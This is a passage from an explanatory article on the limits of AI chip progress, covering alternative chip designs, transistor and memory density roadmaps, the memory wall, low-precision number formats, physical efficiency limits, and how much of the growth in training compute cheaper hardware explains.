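The estimate of 2.9 starts from the fact that a chip does not spend all its time on arithmetic. Some operations wait for data from memory, and some are too small to keep the chip busy. Let *r* be the share of time that each kind takes on the old chip, and *s* the factor by which the new node speeds it up:

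speedup = 1 / (*r*_memory / *s*_memory + *r*_arithmetic / *s*_arithmetic + *r*_small / *s*_small)

Suppose a language model takes 100 seconds on the 12nm chip, with 64 seconds for arithmetic, 26 for memory and 10 for small operations. A 3nm chip of the same size has room for about 6.7 times as many arithmetic units, each about 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast and takes 4.4 seconds. Small operations become only about 2.6 times as fast (the square root of 6.7) and take 3.9 seconds. The article assumes memory speed stays the same, so memory still takes 26 seconds. The total is about 34 seconds, so the model runs about 2.9 times as fast.

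More than three quarters of the remaining time is therefore spent on memory, which the article assumes the new node does not speed up. The article justifies this assumption by pointing out that designers can attach faster memory to a chip on any node. They can, so it makes more sense to compare two chips that both have fast memory. If both had four times the bandwidth, the increase from the A100 to the B200, the old chip would take about 80 seconds and the new one about 15, so the program would run more than five times as fast on the new node.

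The factor can exceed 2.9 even with fixed memory speed. *Defying Moore* reports that a speech-recognition program on the V100 spent 80% of its time on operations limited by arithmetic, 15% on operations limited by memory and 5% on small operations. With these shares, the same formula gives a factor of about 4.5.

The article tests the formula by predicting how much faster the A100 runs six programs than the V100. The predicted speedups are 1.8 to 2.4 times, and the measured ones are 1.2 to 2.2 times. The predictions are fairly accurate for most of the programs. However, because the test uses the actual memory bandwidth of both GPUs, it supports the formula but not the assumption that memory would stay the same.

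For the second claim, the article describes two versions of a 12nm chip called Galileo, neither of which has been built. The speeds in the last two rows are relative to the Nvidia GPU in the next column.

| | Smaller Galileo | A100 | Larger Galileo | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 12nm | 7nm | 12nm | 5nm |
| Die area | 498 mm² | 840 mm² | 830 mm² | 840 mm² |
| Peak FP16 speed (trillions) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
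| Inference speed | 2.5 times | 1 | 1.4 times | 1 |
| Training speed | 2.2 times | 1 | 1.1 times | 1 |

The smaller version has about the same peak performance as the A100, so its advantage comes from keeping its arithmetic units busy. Small processors on the chip send data to the arithmetic units before those units request it, and one message can deliver the same data to many units. Galileo also omits a GPU's large register files, which hold the numbers that each core is working on.

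To estimate these speeds, Sankaralingam's group recorded the operations that real programs perform and simulated them on Galileo. They estimated area and power from models of the chip's components. The A100's speeds were measured, and the H100's come from Nvidia's published results. Simulated chips tend to do well in such comparisons because they have no immature software or unexpected faults. Patel and Singh describe a real chip with such problems, AMD's MI300X. Its advertised FP16-class peak of 1,307 trillion operations per second is higher than the H100's, but it reached only about 620 in independent tests and was slower than the H100 in practice.

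The results for the two versions also show how quickly Galileo's advantage shrinks. Galileo easily outperforms the 7nm A100 with a much smaller die. It narrowly outperforms the 5nm H100, except in training the language model BERT, where the H100 uses 8-bit arithmetic and is better. A 12nm Galileo with the H100's peak speed would not fit on the largest possible die. The comparison also uses a 350-watt H100, while the 700-watt version peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second.

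A better design on an old node can therefore make up for one or two generations of transistors, if the simulations are right. This is valuable to a country or company without access to newer nodes. But a competitor could build a similar design on a 3nm node and get both benefits.

### What if chips simply get bigger?

If transistors stop getting smaller, designers can still use more silicon. In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) modelled how much they would need over the next eight process nodes, from 3nm to A1.8 (0.18nm). To keep performance improving at its past rate with current approaches, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to make.

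If the increases were spread evenly over eight nodes, area would grow by about 72% and cost by about 81% with each node. An 800 mm² chip would grow to more than 60,000 mm², larger than today's largest AI chip, Cerebras's WSE-3, which takes up a whole wafer at 46,225 mm². Nobody would pay for such growth in an ordinary product, so performance would probably grow more slowly.

Stacking layers of circuits would provide more area without making the chip wider, but the heat from all the layers would have to leave through the same surface. Yu and Wentzlaff find that liquid cooling could cool a limited number of layers. Each layer also costs money to produce.

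They recommend less specialization in some cases. For a long time, transistors were so plentiful that designers could give each task its own block of circuits, even if most blocks sat idle most of the time. When area is scarce, a block that can switch between several tasks may be better. If a chip has ten blocks of 10 mm² each and only two ever run at once, replacing them with two flexible blocks of 15 mm² each could in principle save 70 mm².

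This is compatible with Thompson and Spanuth's payback model, in which slower progress makes special-purpose chips more attractive. They model whether to build a separate chip for one large task, while Yu and Wentzlaff study how to divide the area of a chip that has many tasks. AI datacenters are closer to the first case, because they keep thousands of chips busy with very similar work. But the advice about flexibility matters for them too. If new chips are not much better, datacenters will keep old ones longer, and those chips will have to run models invented after they were designed.

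### Why narrow chips age quickly

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because, although most of the algorithms existed, CPUs multiplied matrices too slowly to train networks with many layers.

AI chips have since made it harder to pursue ideas that don't suit them. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design meant to help image-recognition networks handle rotated objects and the way parts form a whole. They use operations that CPUs handle reasonably well but that run very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Researchers who want to try such an idea have to accept slow experiments or write their own low-level software. We cannot know how many good ideas they have dropped for this reason.

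The risk for a chip's designer is that researchers change direction. Hooker reports that a chip is worth building only if its use lasts more than three years. Development takes another two to three years, so the designer has to guess what models will look like five or six years ahead. Faster development would shorten this forecast. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reports a nine-month development cycle for OpenAI's first chip, which would bring the forecast down to about four years.

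The hardware lottery also helps keep existing chips useful, because people choose or adapt models to suit them. If researchers mostly try ideas that run well on matrix hardware, future models will keep using it. Patel and Singh describe something similar in language models, whose developers have repeatedly changed how the models store information about earlier text to reduce the memory bandwidth they need.

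Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, offers a simple model of how much of a chip to specialise. Amdahl's Law says that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as that part matters. Lu divides the work into a share 1 − *S*, which has settled down, and a share *S*, where more computing still improves the results. Lu assumes that the second share has to run on programmable hardware because its methods keep changing. If the designer gives a fraction *x* of the chip to fixed circuits that are *R* times as efficient at the settled work, the running time is:

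time = (1 − *S*) / (1 + (*R* − 1)*x*) + *S* / (1 − *x*)

More fixed circuitry speeds up the first term but leaves less room for the work in the second. Moving a tiny part of the chip to fixed circuits saves time in proportion to (1 − *S*)(*R* − 1) and costs time in proportion to *S*. It is therefore worthwhile only if:

*R* > 1 / (1 − *S*)

The table shows the best choice when fixed circuits are ten times as efficient.

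| Share of work that keeps changing | Best share of the chip for fixed circuits | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 2% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

At 95%, fixed circuits would have to be more than 20 times as efficient to be worth any space. Lu uses this to explain why GPUs and other AI chips are becoming more programmable. Even the TPU specialises in matrix arithmetic in general rather than in any one model.

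The model only illustrates the problem, because its result depends heavily on *S* and nobody knows the value of *S* for AI. Its assumption that changing work gains nothing from fixed circuits is also too strict, since tensor cores are quite specialised and have sped up almost every new kind of network. Networks differ mostly in how their matrix multiplications fit together. Building only the multiplication into a chip therefore carries a small risk, much smaller than building in the arrangement as well.

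### Chips for a single model

The Canadian company Taalas has taken specialization about as far as it can go. Its HC1 chip runs a single language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose 8 billion weights are built permanently into its circuits. Other chips spend much of their time and energy fetching weights from memory, which the HC1 avoids. According to *Hardwired*, a March 2026 newsletter article, Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200.

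Nobody had published an independent test by then. The comparison also measures speed for one user, and GPUs do better in total output because they serve many users at once. Still, AMD found the approach attractive enough to agree to buy Taalas in August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports. That is a commercial success for a company that had shown its first chip only in February, but it is little evidence of whether customers will want such chips.

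The drawback is that each new model requires a new chip, and Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) notes that companies release leading models every few months. Taalas partly addresses this in two ways. The HC1 can store small sets of additional weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* reports that the company needs to change only two of the chip's metal layers for a new model, which the company says takes two months. Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1* doubts this schedule because producing and checking a new chip normally takes several months.

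Size may be the more serious problem. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors on an 815 mm² die, close to the largest possible, but holds only a small model, at about 6.6 transistors per weight. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such chips, with as many transistors as 20 Rubin GPUs. A GPU keeps the weights in separate memory chips, so a larger model does not need more transistors on the GPU itself. The most specialised AI chip therefore depends on transistor density more directly than a GPU does. Taalas plans to spread larger models over several chips and store weights in 4 bits, but this would only partly solve the problem.

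The British company Graphcore made a chip with many small processors that worked independently, each with its own memory nearby. Patel and Singh report that the company struggled commercially and that another company acquired it in 2024. The chip could run many kinds of neural network, so it is hard to blame the failure on the design being too specialized. The survey finds that Nvidia's competitors often have good hardware but less mature software, and a new design has to overcome this disadvantage however well it uses its transistors.

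Etched, an American company, has chosen a middle course. Its Sohu chip runs only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, but it can run many different ones, so it can remain useful when new models are released, as long as they are also transformers. Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* reported in June 2026 that the company had raised $800 million, claimed $1 billion in orders and had apparently built its first racks. Etched makes Sohu on a 4nm node, so the chip still relies on recent progress in transistors for part of its speed.

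## What limits the next generations of AI chips?

Memory is the tightest limit. When an AI chip generates text, it often spends most of its time waiting for data, and the fast memory inside the chip has almost stopped shrinking. Transistor density should keep rising, but industry plans imply that it will double only about every seven years. The number of bits used to store each number can be halved at most twice more. Manufacturers can also link more chips together, which makes the whole system faster but does not always make the work cheaper.

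### How much denser will transistors get?

TSMC began volume production on its 2nm node, N2, in late 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, N2 fits up to 20% more transistors into the same area than N3E, a version of the 3nm node, for chips that contain only logic, and 15% more for chips that also contain memory and analog circuits. Rubin had about 60% more transistors than Blackwell, nearly all because of a denser node. A GPU that moves from 3nm to N2 will gain much less.

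Imec, a Belgian research institute that works with most large chipmakers, updated its roadmap for later nodes in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the gate pitch and cell height for each node. The gate pitch is the smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring transistor gates. The cell height is the height of the standard blocks engineers use to build logic circuits. Multiplying the two gives an area, and density rises as that area shrinks.

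| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Area (nm²) | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

Density would double about every seven years, growing 3.2-fold in 12 years rather than the 64-fold that doubling every two years would produce. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites an estimate of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2 logic, and SemiWiki separately forecasts about 757 million by 2034. That 2.4-fold increase over about nine years is nearly the same pace.

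TSMC does not plan to increase density any faster over the next few years. When it announced the A14 node, it promised over 20% more logic density than N2. By July 2026, the figure was "nearly 20%", according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). A13, due in 2029, takes up 6% less area than A14 (TSMC, 2026). Together, these two steps would increase density by about 28% in four years.

Such plans also tend to slip. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a long-term forecast by chip industry experts. IRDS (2020) did not count the finest logic wiring planned for 2028 and later among the features that manufacturers knew how to make. It forecast wires with a half-pitch of 8nm (half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires) for 2028, but a later edition moved the date to 2033. The delay is partly a choice, because chipmakers have found other ways to save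 space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip to leave more room for signal wires on the front.

Tom's Hardware concludes that Moore's Law survives on this roadmap because the number of transistors per square millimetre keeps rising. But the gate pitch, another measure of scaling, stays at 42nm from about 2030 to 2036. From the A7 node onwards, imec expects much of the gain in density to come from stacking two types of transistor that now sit side by side. Stacking needs more manufacturing steps, each of which can introduce defects. IRDS (2023) warns that defects per exposure would have to fall about tenfold with each node, many times faster than they do now.

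Increasing density may also stop making transistors cheaper. Many reports put the price of an N2 wafer at $30,000. In *IEDM 2025*, Jones (2025), an analyst at TechInsights, estimates that a 3nm wafer costs thousands of dollars less than $20,000. At $30,000, an N2 wafer would cost more than 1.5 times as much for 1.15 times the transistors, so each transistor would cost at least 30% more (1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30). Jones doubts that large customers will pay this much. However, if a 3nm wafer costs $18,000, an N2 wafer would have to cost less than $20,700 for transistors to get cheaper.

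### Why on-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking

An AI chip keeps the numbers it is working on in SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the logic. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that at TSMC's 3nm node, logic kept shrinking roughly on trend while SRAM hardly shrank at all.

N2 raised SRAM density by 10% over the previous node, to 38.1 million bits per square millimetre (LaPedus, 2025, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*). The 5nm generation, which entered production in 2020, had a density of 32 million, according to Lammers. SRAM density therefore grew by only 19% in more than five years, and at that pace it would take over 20 years to double.

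Sources disagree about how TSMC achieved the gain on N2. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports that the cell storing each bit shrank from 0.021 to 0.0175 square micrometres. LaPedus gives 0.021 for N2 as well, which would mean that the cell did not shrink. LaPedus's account seems more reliable because it covers a later and more detailed presentation, in which TSMC explained that it had reduced the circuits around the cells. One wire can now serve 512 cells instead of 256. The Tom's Hardware article appeared before TSMC presented its paper, and Jones notes that the paper contained no cell size.

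If the cell did stay the same size, there is little left to gain this way. A square millimetre completely filled with such cells would hold 47.6 million bits (1 / 0.021), only 25% more than N2 achieves.

Designers can instead put the memory on a separate piece of silicon. AMD has bonded extra cache on top of some processors since 2022. An older node is nearly as good for SRAM and costs less, so this can save money as well as space. Imec wants to go further and build memory into the interposer, the layer of silicon that connects an AI chip to its memory stacks. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes a rise in density from about 40 million bits per square millimetre now to 300 million in 2041. A model with 70 billion weights of 4 bits each would then need about 930 mm² of this memory instead of 7,000 mm². But the plan depends on several technologies that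 are not yet in production.

### Why chips wait for memory

SRAM takes up too much space to hold a large model, so GPUs keep most weights in DRAM, a denser kind of memory outside the main die. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of DRAM dies beside the GPU. Bandwidth is how much data the GPU can read or write per second.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the bandwidth of Nvidia's top GPUs grew by 29.6% a year, while their FP16 speed grew by 68.7%. The number of operations a GPU can do in the time it takes to fetch one byte therefore grew by 30% a year (1.687 / 1.296 = 1.30), doubling every 2.6 years. This gap is called the memory wall.

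The gap matters only for some kinds of work. Patel and Singh use the roofline model to tell which:

speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

The last term is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves. Nvidia's B300 has a peak of 2,250 trillion FP16 operations per second and a bandwidth of about 8 trillion bytes per second, so a program must do at least 2,250 / 8 ≈ 281 operations per byte to reach the peak.

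Suppose a training step multiplies two 6,000-by-6,000 matrices. This takes 2 × 6,000³ operations, or 432 billion. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, each with 36 million numbers of 2 bytes, so it moves 216 million bytes. It therefore does 2,000 operations per byte, well above 281, so the arithmetic units limit the speed. This assumes that each number crosses the memory connection only once, which is slightly optimistic because the chip has to work on large matrices in pieces.

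A language model generates text one token at a time and uses all its weights for each token. With 70 billion weights in FP16, the chip reads 140 billion bytes per token and does one operation per byte, because each two-byte weight takes a multiplication and an addition. The chip can read the weights only 57 times a second, so it produces 57 tokens per second, although its arithmetic units could handle about 16,000.

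Serving many users at once helps because they share each reading of the weights. But the chip must also reread each user's key-value cache, the stored results of processing the earlier text. For a LLaMA model with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh put this cache at 1.3 billion bytes per 4,000 tokens. With 64 users at that length, the chip reads 223 billion bytes to generate one token for each user.

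| Work on a B300 | Operations per byte | Speed that memory allows (trillion operations per second) | Speed reached | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | 2,000 | 16,000 | 2,250 | 100% |
| Text for one user | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Text for 64 users | 40 | 320 | 320 | 14% |

These speeds leave out the smaller amount of arithmetic done on the cache. A B300 with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would train faster but would generate text no faster in either case.

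Better methods can reduce some of the demand on memory. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 would raise the output for one user from 57 to about 230 tokens per second. Developers have also made the cache smaller. LLaMA-3 8B needs about a quarter as much cache as the slightly smaller LLaMA-2 7B because several parts of LLaMA-3 share the same stored results. Patel and Singh report that a newer method, used in DeepSeek's models, reduces the cache by about a factor of ten compared with the original design.

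Chipmakers can also attach more memory. Nvidia lists about 22 trillion bytes per second for Rubin, nearly three times the B300's bandwidth, so the gap between arithmetic and memory does not have to widen with every generation. But bandwidth per dollar on Nvidia's top GPUs grew by only 5.6% a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling about every 13 years, while FP16 speed per dollar doubled every 2.2 years. For a company whose chips are limited mainly by memory bandwidth, hardware has therefore improved far more slowly per dollar than one would expect from the usual price-performance figures.

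Memory was also scarce in 2026. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency, which found that a shortage of HBM began in 2025 and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. Rising memory prices had already contributed to higher GPU rental prices in early 2026. Patel and Singh see the shortage as strong evidence that memory now limits AI more than logic does.

The shortage alone is weak evidence of a technical limit, since new factories could end it without better technology. A more lasting problem is that DRAM density now doubles only about once a decade, by rough estimates. HBM adds capacity by stacking more dies, but each die needs its own silicon. Manufacturers hope to build DRAM cells in many layers on a single die, which could make density grow faster again.

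### How short can numbers get?

Shorter number formats provided much of the past gain in peak speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the formats will keep getting shorter.

The difficulty is rounding. A *b*-bit number can take 2^*b* values. If these are evenly spaced, the largest rounding error is 1 / (2 × (2^*b* − 1)) of the range.

| Bits | Possible values | Largest rounding error | Bits with a shared scale |
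|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.2% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.3% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.5 |

The last column adds an 8-bit scale factor for each group of 16 numbers, as Nvidia does for its 4-bit format. The scale factor stays the same size when the numbers get shorter, so going from 4 bits to 2 would reduce memory use by a factor of only 1.8. Smaller groups would make rounding more accurate but add more overhead.

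Large models have a further problem with outliers. Patel and Singh report that in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, some activations (the numbers passed between layers) are often around 100 times as large as typical ones. Suppose most activations in a group lie between −1 and 1, but one is 100. An 8-bit integer format that covers −100 to 100 has steps of about 0.8, so it still roughly distinguishes −1, 0 and 1. A 4-bit format covering the same range has steps of about 14, so it rounds every typical value to zero.

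Engineers can handle outliers in several ways. They can process them separately in a longer format, rescale the activations and weights to shift some of the difficulty onto the weights, or rotate the data mathematically so that one large value is spread over many smaller ones. Each method makes 4-bit and 8-bit formats more usable but adds some work.

Training is harder than inference at low precision because small errors can build up over many steps. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, and reported accuracy close to that of an 8-bit run. This suggests that 4-bit training can work at a fairly large scale. But Nvidia kept some layers at higher precision, and it sells 4-bit hardware, so it has an interest in the result.

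Shortening the number format of a model's weights reduces accuracy less than shortening that of its activations. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a method that stores weights in 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Software can expand them to a longer format just before multiplying. This saves memory and bandwidth, though not arithmetic, so shorter weights could speed up text generation even if Nvidia never builds a 2-bit tensor core.

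Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) point out in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that shorter formats can also make a chip wait for memory more often. The B300, for example, is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, but 4-bit data takes up at best half as much memory as 8-bit data. A program therefore has to do more calculations with each byte it loads to benefit from the full speedup.

### What can power savings and larger systems add?

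New nodes still save a useful amount of energy. TSMC says N2 uses 25% to 30% less power than N3E at the same speed, and TrendForce reports a further 25% to 30% reduction for A14. Together, these savings would allow 1.8 to 2 times as much work per joule. N3E entered production in 2024 and A14 is due in 2028, so the gain would be 15% to 20% a year. FP16 speed per watt on Nvidia's top GPUs grew by 55% a year in the past, and better chip design would have to make up the difference for that pace to continue.

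TSMC's figures are hard to check. Jones measured the bars in a graph from a draft of TSMC's N2 paper and found a 55% gain in power efficiency over 3nm, compared with the announced 30%. The final version of the paper omitted the graph. Part of the discrepancy may come from different ways of stating the gain, since using 30% less power means doing 43% more work per joule (1 / 0.7 = 1.43).

Better transistors also do less to reduce the energy used to move data. Patel and Singh report that reading 64 bits from off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules with 45nm-era technology. Those 64 bits hold four FP16 weights, so fetching each weight takes at least 325 picojoules. Dally estimates that multiplying and adding two FP16 numbers takes 1.5 picojoules at the same node. HBM uses less energy per bit than ordinary DRAM because the data travels a shorter distance, but when a chip serves a single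 user, fetching the weights still uses far more energy than the arithmetic.

Another way to make a processor faster is to put more dies into one package. The extra dies need more silicon and power, but two small dies can be cheaper than a single die of the same total size because fewer of them come out defective. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

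With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 800 mm² dies would be free of defects, compared with 67% of 400 mm² dies, so the smaller dies would need a third less silicon per working square millimetre. The saving is smaller for GPUs, because manufacturers can switch off a faulty block and sell the rest. Splitting a chip also lets designers make memory and input-output circuits on cheaper nodes. SemiWiki cites a 2021 study in which splitting a large chip could halve its cost, even after the extra packaging. These gains per dollar are real, but a company that has already split its chips well cannot repeat them with each generation.

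Heat limits how densely dies and transistors can be packed. Packages with several dies already draw more than a kilowatt, and imec expects stacked transistors to produce more heat per unit of area and to make that heat harder to remove. It therefore plans to improve cooling and to put voltage regulators inside the package, which reduces the power lost on the way to the transistors.

Rack-scale systems extend the same approach by connecting dozens of GPUs so closely that they can work almost as one. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have 72 times the peak speed of one GPU, but the GPUs also cost 72 times as much, and each is no better than before. For training that already runs near peak speed, the rack alone therefore doesn't improve performance per dollar or per watt.

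For text generation, however, sharing memory can make each GPU more productive. Suppose 72 B300s, each with 288 billion bytes of memory, run the 70-billion-weight model for conversations of 128,000 tokens. Each conversation needs a cache of about 43 billion bytes. A GPU working alone must store all 140 billion bytes of weights, which leaves room for only three conversations. In a rack, the GPUs can store one copy of the weights between them and use the rest of their memory for caches.

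| | 72 separate GPUs | One rack that shares its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | 72 | 1 |
| Conversations at once | 216 | 480 |
| Tokens per second, in total | about 6,400 | about 13,300 |

The rack produces twice as many tokens with the same number of GPUs. This is an upper bound, because the calculation ignores the cost of the connections and the time and energy the GPUs need to exchange data. The advantage is much smaller for short conversations, whose caches take up little space.

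### How far away are the physical limits?

Estimates of how much more efficient chips could become range from a factor of 200 to several million. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) collects the main estimates in what it calls a rough research note. It puts the present level at about 10¹³ operations per joule and cites Epoch AI's estimate that current technology could improve about 200-fold.

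The much higher estimates rely on Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), this is:

*k* × *T* × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

One joule is therefore enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it must erase at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times the present level.

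Ten erasures per operation seems optimistic, because an ordinary 8-bit multiplier combines 64 pairs of bits, adds up the results, and discards most of these intermediate values. With 100 erasures, the limit would be ten times lower. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit if efficiency grew 55% a year, as it has on Nvidia's top GPUs, or 17% a year, about what TSMC's next nodes offer by themselves.

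| Limit | Possible improvement | Years at 55% a year | Years at 17% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current technology | 200 times | 12 | 34 |
| Landauer's limit, 100 erasures per operation | 300,000 times | 29 | 80 |
| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 million times | 34 | 95 |

The starting point is also uncertain because it depends on the number format. A B300 does about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per joule in FP4 but only 4 × 10¹² in FP8, so the distance for 8-bit arithmetic is more than twice what the table shows. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, but no commercial AI chip uses it.

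The estimate of 200 is the most relevant for the next decade or two, because nobody knows how to build a practical chip that comes close to Landauer's limit. Forethought notes that diminishing returns could slow progress long before chips reach any physical limit. All these estimates cover only the energy used for arithmetic, not how quickly memory will improve or what the chips will cost.

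## How much of deep learning's progress is owed to better chips?

Cheaper computing explains roughly a fifth of the growth since 2020 in the compute used to train leading language models. Developers got the rest by spending more. If better algorithms and data also count as progress, cheaper computing's share falls to about an eighth. Both figures probably understate how much deep learning depends on chips, because many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, which need good chips.

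### Training compute before and after 2010

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates of it for 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952, and fitted these trends:

| Systems | Number in the fit | Doubling time (months) | Interval (months) | Growth per year |
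|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17 to 29 | 1.5 times |
| Ordinary, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4 to 9 | 4.3 times |
| Largest, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 8 to 17 | 2.3 times |

Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's Law. Researchers could have achieved nearly all of this growth with flat budgets. Training compute grew about 7 billion-fold over those 58 years. If speed per dollar doubled every two years, cheaper computers account for a factor of 2²⁹, or about 540 million, and larger budgets and longer training for only the remaining factor of 12. The estimate is rough because it rests on 19 systems. Grace's figures suggest that computing became cheaper even faster, in which case budgets would account for even less of the growth.

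After 2010 the two trends separated. Over 12 years, doubling every 5.7 months multiplies compute by about 40 million, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 64.

The third row begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The systems in this row started roughly 100 times above the others, presumably because large companies had larger budgets. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that these systems form a separate group, and the row's slower growth could be noise.

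### What the move to GPUs added

According to Epoch AI's database, training AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than the 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP used by the cat-recognition experiment that came out two months earlier. That experiment ran on 16,000 CPU cores. AlexNet's developers, at the University of Toronto, used GPUs, which made almost as much computing available to a university group.

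Nvidia reported a 35-fold gain from moving AlexNet from a CPU to a GPU, which would take about ten years at the pace of Moore's Law. But a research group can make this move only once, and after that it has to wait for better GPUs. Even if the whole field gained a factor of 35 after 2010, and speed per dollar also rose 64-fold, together they would explain a factor of 2,240 of the 40-million-fold increase. Most of the remaining factor of about 18,000 must have come from larger budgets and longer training.

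A one-time gain should also appear as a sudden jump in the data. Sevilla and colleagues find faster growth from around 2010, but no jump. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that developers noticed how well deep learning responded to more compute and quickly enlarged their small GPU clusters. Growth then slowed once models needed more than about 10²² FLOP, because runs of that size required large dedicated clusters. If this is right, GPUs mattered less for the factor of 35 than for showing people that a bigger budget would produce better results.

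### Dividing today's growth

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and that training costs were climbing 3.5-fold a year. The quotient of the two is the growth in compute per dollar:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

5 = 3.5 × 1.43

To divide the credit between factors that multiply, one can count doublings. Suppose compute grows 8-fold because spending grows 4-fold and compute per dollar 2-fold. Growing 8-fold means doubling three times. Spending accounts for two of the doublings and cheaper compute for one, so their shares are two thirds and one third. The number of doublings is the logarithm to base 2, which also works for factors such as 3.5:

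| | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5 | 1.81 | 78% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.43 | 0.51 | 22% |
| Training compute | 5 | 2.32 | 100% |

Shares measured in doublings add up to the whole, and they are the same over one year or ten. Ordinary percentages would not work, because increases of 250% and 43% compound to one of 400%.

Cheaper compute therefore explains about a fifth of the growth. It contributes half a doubling per year, or one doubling every two years, which is the pace people associate with Moore's Law.

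This calculation works only if both rates describe the same models over the same years. Epoch AI specifies the models and years for its compute figure but not for its cost figure. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that costs had grown more slowly, by 2.4 times a year since 2016. Using 2.4 with the compute growth rate of 5 times a year would raise the share of growth attributed to cheaper compute to 46%, but it would combine the compute of language models since 2020 with the costs of a broader group of models since 2016.

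A safer check uses models for which Epoch AI lists both compute and cost, in 2023 dollars:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 1,600-fold and cost grew 250-fold, so compute per dollar grew about 6.5-fold. Measured in doublings, that accounts for 25% of the growth in compute. Because the costs are rounded to one digit, the true figure could be from 20% to 30%. Three models from two companies are a small sample, but they support the estimate of a fifth much better than the estimate of almost half.

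The growth rate of compute is uncertain too, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 4 to 6 times a year. With the cost figure unchanged, cheaper compute would account for 10% of the growth at the lower end and 30% at the upper end.

### More chips, longer training and faster chips

Compute per dollar depends on more than the price-performance of chips. Developers also get more operations for their money by training in shorter number formats or keeping their chips busy more of the time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes a 12-fold gain over ten years to more efficient hardware and an 8-fold gain to lower precision. These gains are per unit of power, not per dollar, but they suggest that shorter formats contributed almost as much as all other hardware improvements.

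In another analysis, Epoch AI divided the growth since 2018 into three physical causes. It used the ten models with the most training compute at each point in time:

| Cause | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 41% |
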